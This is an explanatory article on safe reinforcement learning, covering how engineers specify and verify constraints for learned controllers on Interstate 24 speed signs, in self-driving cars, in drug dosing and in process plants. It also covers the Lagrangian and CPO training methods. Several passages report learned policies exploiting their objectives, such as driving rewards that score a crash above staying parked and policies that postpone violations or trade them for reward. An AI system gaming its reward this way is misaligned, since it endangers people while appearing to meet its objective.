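# Safe reinforcement learning in driving, medical treatment and industrial control: how constraints are designed and verified

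## Reinforcement learning in cars, clinics and factories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Over many attempts, training adjusts the program to make its total score as large as possible, without anyone telling it which actions were right. The method became famous through board games and video games, where a bad move harms no one. Engineers now also use it for decisions with physical effects, such as how hard a car brakes, how much of a drug a patient receives, or how cold a building's cooling plant keeps its water.

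A reinforcement learning system in a car, clinic or factory has to stay within safety limits even when breaking them would raise its score. A car has to keep its distance, a dose has to stay under a ceiling, and a vessel has to stay below its rated pressure. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how engineers specify such limits, how they keep a learned decision-maker within them, and what evidence can show that they have succeeded.

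### States, actions and rewards

Since March 2024, learned software has operated 67 controllers for electronic speed-limit signs on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks one of five limits, from 30 to 70 miles per hour.

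The *state* is the information available at that moment. Here it is five numbers: the traffic speed at the sign's own sensor, the share of time that vehicles cover that sensor, the same two readings for the next sign upstream, and the limit that the next sign downstream is about to post. The *action* is the limit the sign posts. The *reward* is a number that the training software computes after each step. On I-24 it has three weighted parts, which penalise a high limit in congested traffic, favour a smooth series of slower limits ahead of a queue, and favour a high limit on a clear road. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the state to an action. All the I-24 signs share one policy, a neural network.

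A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

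In an invented example with γ = 0.9 and three steps, posting 70 mph just before a queue earns 3 at first, then −5 and −5 as drivers brake hard, for a discounted total of 3 − 4.5 − 4.05 = −5.55. Posting 50 mph earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A rule based only on the first reward would post 70 mph, even though 50 mph has the higher total.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Real roads, patients and plants fit this loosely. Each I-24 sign has only local readings, averaged over a time window, and the signs affect one another, so Zhang and colleagues use a version of the model with many decision-makers. Engineers often narrow the gap by giving the policy a short history of measurements. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*,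 note that recent observations are often enough to estimate the relevant state. A proof about a Markov decision process applies only to the model, which may not include a truck that has stopped where no sensor reaches.

### Why training happens in simulators and old records

A program that learns by trial and error sometimes does things nobody would recommend. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a standard exercise in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The program can push left, push right or do nothing. With some probability it picks a random action instead of the one it currently rates best, because otherwise it might never find a better one. Performance fluctuates during training and at times gets worse. The paper also says that the methods best suited to control problems of this kind need extremely large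 amounts of data and offer no safety guarantees.

Random actions are harmless when a system controls a simulated cart, but they can make a real car swerve or open a valve in a plant. Doctors do randomise patients, but only between treatments they consider defensible, not across every dose a pump can deliver. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes an executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, who says software users can hit refresh, whereas with a car "you have to deal with the consequences".

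One substitute is a simulator. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy in traffic-simulation software, with eight signs on a seven-mile stretch, a jam caused by a busy on-ramp, and driver compliance set at only 5 percent. They then tested it on a simulated copy of 17 miles of the westbound road with 34 signs. Before switching it on, they also fed it live sensor data without letting it control the real signs. Driving companies also use simulation, on a much larger scale. Waymo (2026), announcing a new simulator, says it has driven billions of virtual miles. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that uses feedback from simulation.

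A policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that not all experts believe AI-generated driving worlds match reality closely enough. A common remedy is to vary the simulator at random during training, so that the policy cannot depend on any one version of it. This works if the real world lies within the range of variation, which is an assumption. It also reduces performance somewhat, and Schoellig and colleagues point out that engineers can hardly tell in advance by how much.

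The other substitute is past records. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from decisions that people or older controllers have already made, with no new trials on the real system. It suits hospitals and plants, which hold years of logs. Its typical weakness is distribution shift, where the new policy reaches situations or picks actions that the records barely cover. For example, if no doctor in the records gave a large dose to a patient with failing kidneys, the records contain no evidence of the result, and training can assign that choice an unrealistically high value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this error for offline learners in general.

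Some systems that deal with people mix the approaches. Extensive exploration data are often unavailable for such systems, so *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a cycle of limited learning during a deployment, offline analysis afterwards, and another deployment with a redesigned policy. The cycle is sensible, but each round produces a new policy, and tests of the old policy do not automatically apply to the new one.

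### Three roles for a learned policy

What a constraint must do depends on where the policy is used. A *constraint* is a written limit on states, actions or costs that the policy must respect whatever the reward. A *cost* is a number, separate from the reward, that counts unsafe events or time outside a limit.

In the first role, the policy acts directly. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) covers a field test of 100 cars on I-24 in November 2022, in which learned policies tried to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. One class of policy commanded the car's acceleration. A learned policy that sets the flow of an insulin pump also acts directly, as does the one that moves valves at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan. A bad decision will take effect unless engineers add something to stop it, so the constraint has to hold at every step, and any check has to finish before the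 action takes effect. Many designs therefore add a *guard*, a separate component that checks each proposed action and can block or change it. Waymo (2026) describes a guard in its cars that compares every planned path with physical limits and traffic law.

In the second role, the policy sets targets for an existing controller. The 100-car test included a version of this, in which another class of policy worked through the car's own adaptive cruise control. In buildings with cooling equipment run by Trane, a learned policy chooses set-points, and the plant's older controllers track them. The older controllers keep their own protections, and there is an obvious *fallback*, meaning a simpler controller, manoeuvre or person that takes over when the guard rejects the policy's action. The constraint has to keep each target inside an allowed range and prevent harmful effects later. The first is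 easy because software can refuse any target outside the range. The second is harder because an allowed set-point can still lead to an overheated room an hour later. In the cooling system, Rawat explains, limits on the action hold by construction, while limits on future sensor readings depend on a prediction.

In the third role, the policy advises a person. A program that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives its answer to a doctor, who may ignore it. The I-24 signs belong here too, because although the posted limits are regulations, a car slows down only if its driver decides to. A constraint on advice therefore has to account for how people respond. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, report that the transportation authority did not allow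 posted limits to stray far from the actual traffic speed, so that the signs would be easy to explain to motorists. The rule excluded some more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves.

Having a human make the final decision makes an advisory system safe only if that person notices errors in time and has grounds for overruling the system. If a tired doctor accepts every recommendation, the system in effect controls the treatment, without the checks that engineers would have built into a system designed to act directly.

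### Prediction and planning under the same label

Products sold as "AI control" often contain no reinforcement learning. Some are supervised predictors, trained on examples with the right answer attached, such as past patients labelled by whether they developed sepsis. Their forecasts may trigger an alarm or feed a fixed rule, but the programs have not learned what to do. For Rawat, the choice between the two methods depends on feedback, meaning whether a decision changes the data that come next. If it does not, a forecast followed by a fixed rule can do as well as reinforcement learning for much less engineering effort. A weather forecast does not alter the weather, but a dose of a blood-pressure drug alters the next reading, and the next decision depends on that reading.

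Others use *model predictive control*, a method with a long history in the process industries. At each step, the controller uses an explicit model to predict the results of different sequences of actions. It selects the best sequence that respects the limits, carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements and repeats the process. For example, if a vehicle must not exceed a certain speed and the model predicts speed accurately, the engineer writes the speed limit into the problem and the controller searches only for plans that obey it.

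Unlike predictive control, reinforcement learning does most of its heavy computation before deployment, often in a simulator, and the finished policy then responds almost at once. In a comparison they call simplified, Reiter and colleagues rate constraint handling as "inherent" in predictive control and "hard to achieve" in reinforcement learning. Predictive control does have this advantage, but it guarantees its limits only for the system as modelled, so an error in how the model represents a car's brakes carries over into the plan.

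The categories also overlap. Some reinforcement-learning programs learn a model and plan with it at every step, which Schoellig and colleagues regard as a form of predictive control. Engineers also train neural networks to copy a slow predictive controller so that it runs faster. Such a network may look like a reinforcement-learning policy, but it is trained by supervised learning, with the predictive controller's outputs as the correct answers.

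Google's data-centre cooling is probably the best-known disputed case. Rawat declines to count it as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that the controller was not doing predictive control, yet writes in the same survey that the Trane work builds on "earlier reinforcement learning" at Google. Since even a careful survey can use the label inconsistently, its use in a sales brochure is weak evidence that a system uses reinforcement learning. Rawat also finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data.

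The label matters because each kind of system needs different evidence. For a predictor, the main evidence is its error rate on new cases, along with an inspection of the rule that uses the forecast. In a predictive controller, the limit is written explicitly, and the uncertainty is about whether the model is accurate and whether the calculation finishes in time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may contain no readable limit, because the limit influenced training and the result is a large set of network weights. Schoellig and colleagues list the built-in guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

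### Verification and validation

The speed limits on the I-24 signs have to follow the US manual on traffic-control devices, which allows a drop of at most 10 mph between one sign and the next as drivers approach slow traffic. This means 70, 60, 50 is legal but 70, 50, 30 is not. One part of the reward encouraged smooth steps, but Zhang and colleagues recognised that the trained policy could still break the rule, so they added a filter that removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one the next sign downstream is due to post.

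*Verification* means showing that a system meets its written constraints. For the 10 mph rule, an engineer can examine the filter, the order in which the signs' speeds are set, and any later step that changes the posted number. *Validation* means showing that the written constraints are the right ones for the real hazard. A system can obey the rule even if a 10 mph step is unsafe in fog or for a loaded truck, and inspecting the software would not reveal the problem.

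Crash records provide some indirect evidence for validation. Zhang and colleagues report 26 percent fewer crashes per unit of exposure and 50 percent fewer secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash. These preliminary figures compare one year with another, so they cannot separate the effect of the 10 mph rule from anything else that changed on the road between the two years.

In driving, medicine and industry, the evidence that a limit holds can be a proof about a mathematical model, an estimate from simulations, tests or past records, or an observation of the system in service. There is evidence of all three kinds for the signs. The filter allows a logical argument about the speeds it lets through. The simulated highway gives estimates that are only as accurate as its simulated drivers. The service record covers about 35 million decisions in six months, with the policy in control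 up to 98 percent of the time and the guards overriding it for the rest.

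## What a safety constraint states

The 10 mph rule for the I-24 signs applies to every posted limit, so a single exception violates it. Many constraints in safe reinforcement learning are looser. Some cap an average over many runs, some cap a probability, and some apply only to the worst runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common mistake to treat safety as a single concept.

Two hypothetical controllers show how much the choice of constraint matters. Each runs a machine with a temperature limit and incurs a cost of 1 for every second above it. Controller A exceeds the limit for 1 second in every run. Controller B stays under it in 99 runs out of 100 and exceeds it for 100 seconds in the other. Both have a mean cost of 1 per run, since 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. If one second above the limit is harmless but a minute can rupture a vessel, B is far more dangerous. If any time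 above the limit ruins the product, A ruins every batch and B ruins one in 100.

| Constraint | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time over the limit at most 1 second | passes (1 s) | passes (1 s) |
| Chance of any violation in a run at most 5% | fails (100%) | passes (1%) |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs at most 10 seconds | passes (1 s) | fails (100 s) |
| At most 1 second over the limit in every run | passes | fails |
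| Never over the limit | fails | fails |

### A budget on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with at least one cost added, and a budget for each cost. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem for a single cost as

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

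where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the budget. E means the average over all the runs the policy could produce, and the cost has its own discount factor, γ_c.

A limit on expected total cost is the most widely used form in research, partly because the cost adds up in the same way as the reward, so methods for one carry over to the other. It suits harms that accumulate and offset each other, such as wear on a pump, but is a poor fit for explosions. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) says that it provides "only statistical safety guarantees" and that limits on averages are typically not enough for engineering systems.

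Discounting weakens the budget further. With γ_c = 0.99, a violation 500 steps from now counts less than a hundredth as much as a violation now. Goodall and colleagues point out that a policy can lower its discounted cost by postponing violations.

The best policy under such a budget may also have to choose some actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but a safety score of −1. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and starting on the right earns 1 on both. Suppose the system starts on the left three times in four, and the average safety score must be at least 0. A policy that always moves right fails, with an average safety score of −0.5. A policy that never moves meets the constraint, but its average reward is only 0.25. A policy that moves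 right from the left state with probability one third has an average safety score of exactly 0 and an average reward of 0.5. The same article notes that random choices are hard to justify in applications such as driving, where somebody has to account for each decision.

### The chance of a violation

A *chance constraint* caps the probability that something goes wrong during a run:

P(sₜ is unsafe for at least one t from 0 to T) ≤ δ

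where T is the last step and δ is the cap, for example 0.05. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint chance constraint, because it covers all the steps of a run together.

Capping the probability of a violation at each step is much weaker than applying the same cap to a whole run. If every step has a 0.1 percent chance of a violation and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63 percent chance of at least one. A stated probability therefore means little unless the constraint specifies whether it applies to a step, a trip or a year of treatment.

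A second version allows some cost and caps the chance of a large total. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, write it as P(Z ≥ z) ≤ δ, where Z is the total cost of a run and z is a threshold. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also uses a threshold on total cost. If z is 10 seconds and δ is 5 percent, A and B both pass. Neither version limits the total cost of a bad run, so B would still pass if its one bad run in 100 lasted 10,000 seconds.

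Chance constraints are hard to handle directly, so engineers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that expected number, so a limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per run guarantees a chance of at most 5 percent. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two constraints are not equivalent. The limit on expected unsafe steps excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint. Controller B, observed once a second, has a 1 percent chance of a violation but averages one unsafe step per run, 20 times the limit.

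Discounting can also weaken the guarantee. According to a correction formula derived by Mestres and colleagues, a nominal cap of 5 percent on a run of 101 steps guarantees only about 8.6 percent when γ = 0.99. The designer can restore the 5 percent guarantee by tightening the budget.

### The average of the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction β of runs. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, define it as

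CVaR_β(Z) = the smallest value, over all numbers z, of z + E[max(0, Z − z)]/β

and a constraint then requires CVaR_β(Z) ≤ d. For controller B with β = 0.01, setting z = 0 gives 0 + 1/0.01 = 100 seconds, and no other z gives less. For A, the smallest value is 1 second, at z = 1. The choice of β matters a good deal. At β = 0.05, B's figure falls to 20 seconds, because four-fifths of its "worst" 5 percent are runs with no violation at all.

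Akella and colleagues also mention a more intuitive definition of CVaR, which averages the runs that cost at least the *value at risk*, the cost that all but a fraction β of runs stay within. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for B. Since 99 percent of B's runs cost nothing, its value at risk at β = 0.01 is 0. Every run costs at least 0, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives 1 second. Chow and colleagues give the shortcut for continuous costs, which vary smoothly. Safety costs are often zero in nearly every run and large in a few, so anyone computing CVaR from safety records should use the full formula.

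A limit on CVaR implies a chance constraint, but the reverse does not hold. If the worst 1 percent of runs average no more than 10 seconds, then at least 99 percent of runs stay within 10 seconds. The meaning of the subscript on CVaR varies between papers. For the worst 5 percent of runs, Akella and colleagues would write 0.05, the size of the tail, while Chow and colleagues would write 0.95, the confidence level.

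### Limits at every step

A *hard constraint* must hold at every step of every run:

P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξₜ) = 1 for every t

The limit ξₜ may change with time, as a speed limit does along a road. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from all three sectors: a minimum distance between vehicles, a maximum dose and a maximum pressure. The similar constraint E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξₜ for every t is much weaker because it averages each step's cost across runs, so a low pressure in one run can offset a high pressure in another.

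A hard limit can also apply to the total over a run, written P(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ) = 1. This form suits a drug with a maximum daily dose.

Engineers often describe the permitted states as a shape. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lists several shapes. A box gives each measurement its own range, aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ. A set of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b, can link measurements, for example so that the highest permitted pressure falls as temperature rises. An exclusion removes a region, such as the space an obstacle occupies.

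### Invariant sets

A system can be within its limits and already certain to break them. Suppose a tank must not fill above 100 cm. The level is rising by 6 cm a minute, and the valve can reduce that rate by at most 2 cm a minute each minute. Even if the controller starts closing the valve immediately, the level will rise by another 6, then 4, then 2 cm, a total of 12. A tank now at 90 cm will therefore reach at least 102 cm, whatever the controller does. The highest level from which the controller can still keep the tank within its limit is 88 cm.

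An *invariant set* excludes such doomed states. It is a set C of safe states such that

for every state s in C, some action a gives P(s′ is in C | s, a) = 1

where s′ is the next state. Once inside, the system can always stay inside. For the tank, if the rate is 2k cm a minute, with k a whole number, C contains the levels h for which h + k(k + 1) ≤ 100. One minute of closing the valve raises h by 2k and lowers k by 1, which leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so the next state is in C as well.

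The definition guarantees only that a suitable action exists. The policy, or a guard acting in its place, still has to choose it. The set also depends on the model. If the real valve sticks and closes at half the assumed speed, 88 cm is too high. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), a suitable budget on expected cost implies that the policy keeps the system inside a chosen set, but only with a stated level of confidence.

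### Rules over time

Some rules concern a sequence of events, so no single state shows whether the system has obeyed them. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a limit on a vehicle's average speed over a period.

*Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for rules of this kind. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". An ordinary hard constraint is G(not unsafe). A rule for a plant might be G(high pressure → X(relief valve open)), which means that whenever pressure is high, the relief valve is open one step later. A rule for a drug pump might be

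G(dose → X((not dose) U lockout over))

which means that after each dose, the pump gives no other until a lockout period has ended.

To follow this rule, the pump needs a timer as well as a blood reading. In general, software can translate the formula into a small automaton, which records how far the sequence has progressed. The automaton's state is then added to the information the policy receives, and the rule becomes a limit on this combined state, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. Designers can also set a probability, for example by requiring that 99 percent of runs satisfy the formula.

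Engineers can detect a violation of a rule that must always hold, such as a pump's lockout rule, from a single log entry. If the rule is that a valve must eventually open, no finite log can prove a violation, because the valve could still open later. Such a rule is therefore of little use to a safety engineer unless it includes a deadline.

### Why a penalty is not a constraint

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises r − λc, where c is the safety cost and λ is its weight. This does not forbid violations, because a policy can still gain more reward from one than it loses to the penalty.

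Suppose a plant policy loses 50 points for each second above a temperature limit. A cautious plan earns 1,000 points and stays below the limit. A hotter plan earns 1,600 points but exceeds the limit for 10 seconds, for a net score of 1,600 − 500 = 1,100, so training selects it. If the engineer doubles the penalty to 100, the hotter plan scores only 600. But if the product's price then doubles, the cautious plan scores 2,000 and the hotter plan scores 3,200 − 1,000 = 2,200, so training selects the hotter plan again. With any finite penalty λ per second, a violation raises the score whenever the extra reward exceeds λ times the extra seconds above the limit. A hard constraint rules out the hotter plan regardless of its reward.

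*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found this problem in published research on learned driving. It examined ten reward functions closely, and nine were described in enough detail to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. The paper also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. These were research projects, and one used a racing game, but the results show how easily a penalty that looks severe can be far too small.

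One argument for small penalties is that an unskilled policy may learn never to move if crashes are penalized too heavily early in training. The same paper suggests raising the penalty's weight gradually to its proper value as driving improves. This helps with learning, but even at the final weight, the policy can still trade crashes against other rewards.

Sometimes no fixed weight on the safety score produces the right policy. In the two-state example, a weight below 1 makes the policy always move right, which breaks the budget. A weight above 1 makes it never move, which wastes half the available reward. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, including those that break the budget. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for a one-variable problem, where every weight gives a solution that either violates the limit or satisfies it by a large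 margin, at the expense of the objective. A penalty that applies only above the limit avoids some of these problems. But *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constrained problem only as the weight grows without bound, and large weights can make training noisy and the policy overcautious.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints allow more accountability than penalties. On I-24, the limit of 10 mph between signs is public, anyone can check it, and changing it to 15 would be an obvious relaxation. Lowering a penalty weight from 0.8 to 0.6 might have the same effect on the road, but it would look like routine tuning. The researchers accept that penalties suit preferences with no fixed limit, such as how to balance a smoother ride against a shorter trip. The I-24 system uses both a reward term for smooth steps and a filter for the legal maximum.

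Some training methods automatically adjust the penalty for unsafe behavior until the policy meets a stated limit. An engineer can still check the finished policy against that limit.

### Safety in training and safety in service

A constraint must also specify when it applies. *Training safety* means that the system satisfies the constraint while it is still learning, including when it tries unfamiliar actions. *Deployment safety* means that the finished policy satisfies it in service. Neither guarantees the other, since a policy that crashed repeatedly in simulation can be safe in service, and one that learned without incident under close supervision can be unsafe without it.

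Process plants typically need hard constraints both during and after training, according to Bloor and colleagues, whereas standard methods mainly offer statistical safety for the finished policy. A table by Wachi and colleagues supports this. It lists 18 methods that learn by interaction under a budget on expected cost, and it records no theoretical safety guarantee for 12 of them, a guarantee only after training has converged for five, and a guarantee that also covers training for one. By contrast, nine of the ten methods for hard limits at every step have guarantees both during and after training, under their own assumptions about the system.

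A guarantee of safety throughout training may not cover every run. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* uses "anytime" to mean that the constraints hold at every training iteration. These constraints limit expected cost, so each successive policy may stay within budget while some of its individual runs exceed it.

Training safety matters most when a policy learns on real equipment or real patients, rather than in a simulator or from old records. If engineers keep updating the policy after its release, training and deployment overlap, and the system needs both kinds of safety at once.

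### Three ways a constraint can fail

An accident can happen even when engineers have written constraints with care. The failures fall into three kinds, which call for different evidence.

An *uncovered hazard* is a danger that no constraint mentions. An insulin pump may limit each dose but not the total over several hours, so a series of permitted doses can add up to an overdose without violating any written constraint. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* makes the same point about rewards, where leaving something out amounts to indifference about it. The form of a constraint can also leave a hazard uncovered. A mean budget of 1 second does not limit single runs, so controller B's 100-second excursion does not violate it. Finding uncovered hazards is a task for validation rather than verification, and relies on hazard analysis, accident records and people who know the process.

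A *broken constraint* covers the hazard, but the system violates it. For example, a building has a written maximum temperature, but the cooling policy lets a room exceed it. Training may have been inadequate, a guard may have acted too late, or the weather may have been hotter than anything in the simulator. A single violation proves that a hard constraint is broken, but a constraint on an average or a probability can hold despite one bad run, so investigators need many runs to tell whether it is broken.

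A *wrong estimate* means that the constraint holds for the system's estimates but not in the world itself. A car may stay 5 metres from a pedestrian's measured position when the pedestrian is really 3 metres away. Akella and colleagues describe a robot whose cost depends on its distance to the measured obstacle, and software can only check that measured distance. If the error is never more than 2 metres, requiring a measured gap of 7 metres guarantees a real gap of at least 5. That margin doesn't help with a pedestrian the sensors miss entirely, because the software has no distance to check. The system's log will then show that it obeyed the rule, so investigators need an independent measurement, such as one from another camera or a second thermometer in the vessel, to discover the violation.

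## Training a policy under a constraint

Training under a budget on expected cost is difficult partly because the program usually learns what a policy costs only by running it.

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies and a budget that limits its average cost per run to 1. The fast policy earns a reward of 10 per run at a cost of 4, and the slow one earns 6 at a cost of 0. As in the earlier two-state example, the best choice is to pick between them at random. Using the fast policy in a quarter of the runs gives an average cost of 0.25 × 4 = 1, which just meets the budget, and an average reward of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, compared with 6 for the slow policy alone.

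This is a *mixture policy*, which means drawing one policy at random at the start of a run and following it to the end (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*). The robot's mixture meets the budget only on average, and one run in four still incurs a cost of 4.

### A price on cost

The *Lagrangian method* gives cost a price and lets the price move. It works with the quantity

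L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, d is the budget, and λ is the price, which is never negative. Training alternates between two steps. With the price fixed, it improves the policy on the reward r − λc, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Then it measures the policy's cost and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

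where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Researchers call methods of this kind *primal-dual*, because they adjust the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable) together.

With multiplier λ, the robot's fast policy scores 10 − 4λ and the slow one scores 6, so training picks the fast policy when λ is below 1 and the slow policy when it is above 1. With η = 0.1, each round with the fast policy raises λ by 0.3 and each round with the slow policy lowers it by 0.1. If the slow policy wins the tie at 1.0, λ rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, then cycles through 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 without settling. Each cycle contains one fast round and three slow ones, so the average over the rounds is exactly the best mixture, but no single round produces it. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either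 the fast policy, which uses four times the budget, or the slow one, which earns a reward of 6.

We can still use the multiplier λ to find the best reward that satisfies the constraint. For any λ, the highest achievable value of L is the larger of 10 − 3λ and 6 + λ. That value is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 7, the reward of the best mixture. This agreement is called *strong duality*. Kushwaha and colleagues explain why it can hold in small problems with a known model. If the unknowns are how often each state and action occur together, then the reward, the cost and the laws of motion are all linear in those unknowns, and a standard linear program finds the best policy without a multiplier. Engineers use multipliers when the model is unknown or has too many states to list.

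In practice, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the safety cost in training, tends to lag behind the policy. *CSPO* describes how the policy is unsafe while the multiplier is still small and too cautious once it has grown large. The paper adds a second term to the multiplier whenever the policy exceeds its cost limit. This term grows with the excess and, to avoid overshooting, shrinks where a small change in the policy would change the cost sharply. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead uses a feedback controller to adjust the multiplier in response to the cost, and reports smaller oscillations in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that sets a different multiplier for each state, which suits limits that must hold in every state rather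 than on average.

### What convergence theorems promise

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove two theorems that are among the strongest recent results for primal-dual learning. Both cover problems with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, and hold with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired. If the final policy may exceed the budget by a small amount ε, about SAH³/ε² training runs are enough to bring its reward within ε of the best. If it must not exceed the budget at all, about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) runs are enough, where ζ is the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. Both formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

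The second formula is larger than the first by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps per run and ζ is the gap. With 100 steps per run, the stricter guarantee takes about 100 times as many runs if the gap is 10, and about 10,000 times as many if the gap is 1. Guaranteeing a limit that is barely achievable therefore takes a very large number of runs.

"Zero violation" in this theorem means that the expected cost of the final policy, which mixes the policies from many updates of the Lagrange multiplier, stays within the limit. Individual runs may exceed the limit, and so may policies tried during training. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, which excludes most policies that read camera images or continuous sensor values.

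Theorems for neural networks give weaker guarantees. *CSPO* proves that training approaches a policy that small adjustments cannot noticeably improve, with an excess cost of at most ε in a local approximation of the problem. Larger changes might still yield a much better policy. The proof assumes that reward and cost change smoothly with the network's weights and that some policy stays under the budget by some margin. Its bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

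### Small updates inside the budget

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy during training within budget, not just the last. Their method, CPO, starts from a current policy π_k and looks for a slightly different policy π that solves

maximise E[A_r(s, a)] subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The *advantage* A_r(s, a) is the extra future reward from taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy π_k, and A_c is the same for cost. The averages are over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would choose. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ caps that difference because predictions based on the current policy's data are reliable only for similar policies.

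In each update, the algorithm runs the current policy and estimates the advantages. It then solves a simplified problem that uses linear approximations of reward and cost, and shortens the proposed step until the estimated cost fits the budget. If no nearby policy fits the budget, the algorithm only reduces cost in that update, without trying to improve reward.

If the robot has one network that can choose randomly between fast and slow driving, CPO would start from slow driving, raise the share of fast runs a little at a time, and stop near one quarter. This avoids jumping between always driving fast and always driving slowly.

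The method comes with a worst-case bound for each update:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c/(1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound assumes that the algorithm solves the local problem exactly, with accurate averages. Even then it can be loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, the second term is about 140, so a policy with a budget of 25 could cost 165 without contradicting the theorem. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that guarantees the budget outright, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

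In simulations, constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept close to the limit. One task rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but limited how much it could leave a narrower safe zone. A primal-dual method, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run at about the 350th update. Violations then spiked because the weight could not rise fast enough. Fixed weights did worse. With a weight of 1, the robot far exceeded the limit, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

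### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An ordinary policy cannot tell whether it has already spent its budget in the current run. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, fix this by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step

z ← (z − c)/γ_c

where c is the cost of that step and γ_c is the cost's discount factor. With γ_c = 1, as in their experiments, this is plain subtraction. As long as z is at least 0 the policy receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step.

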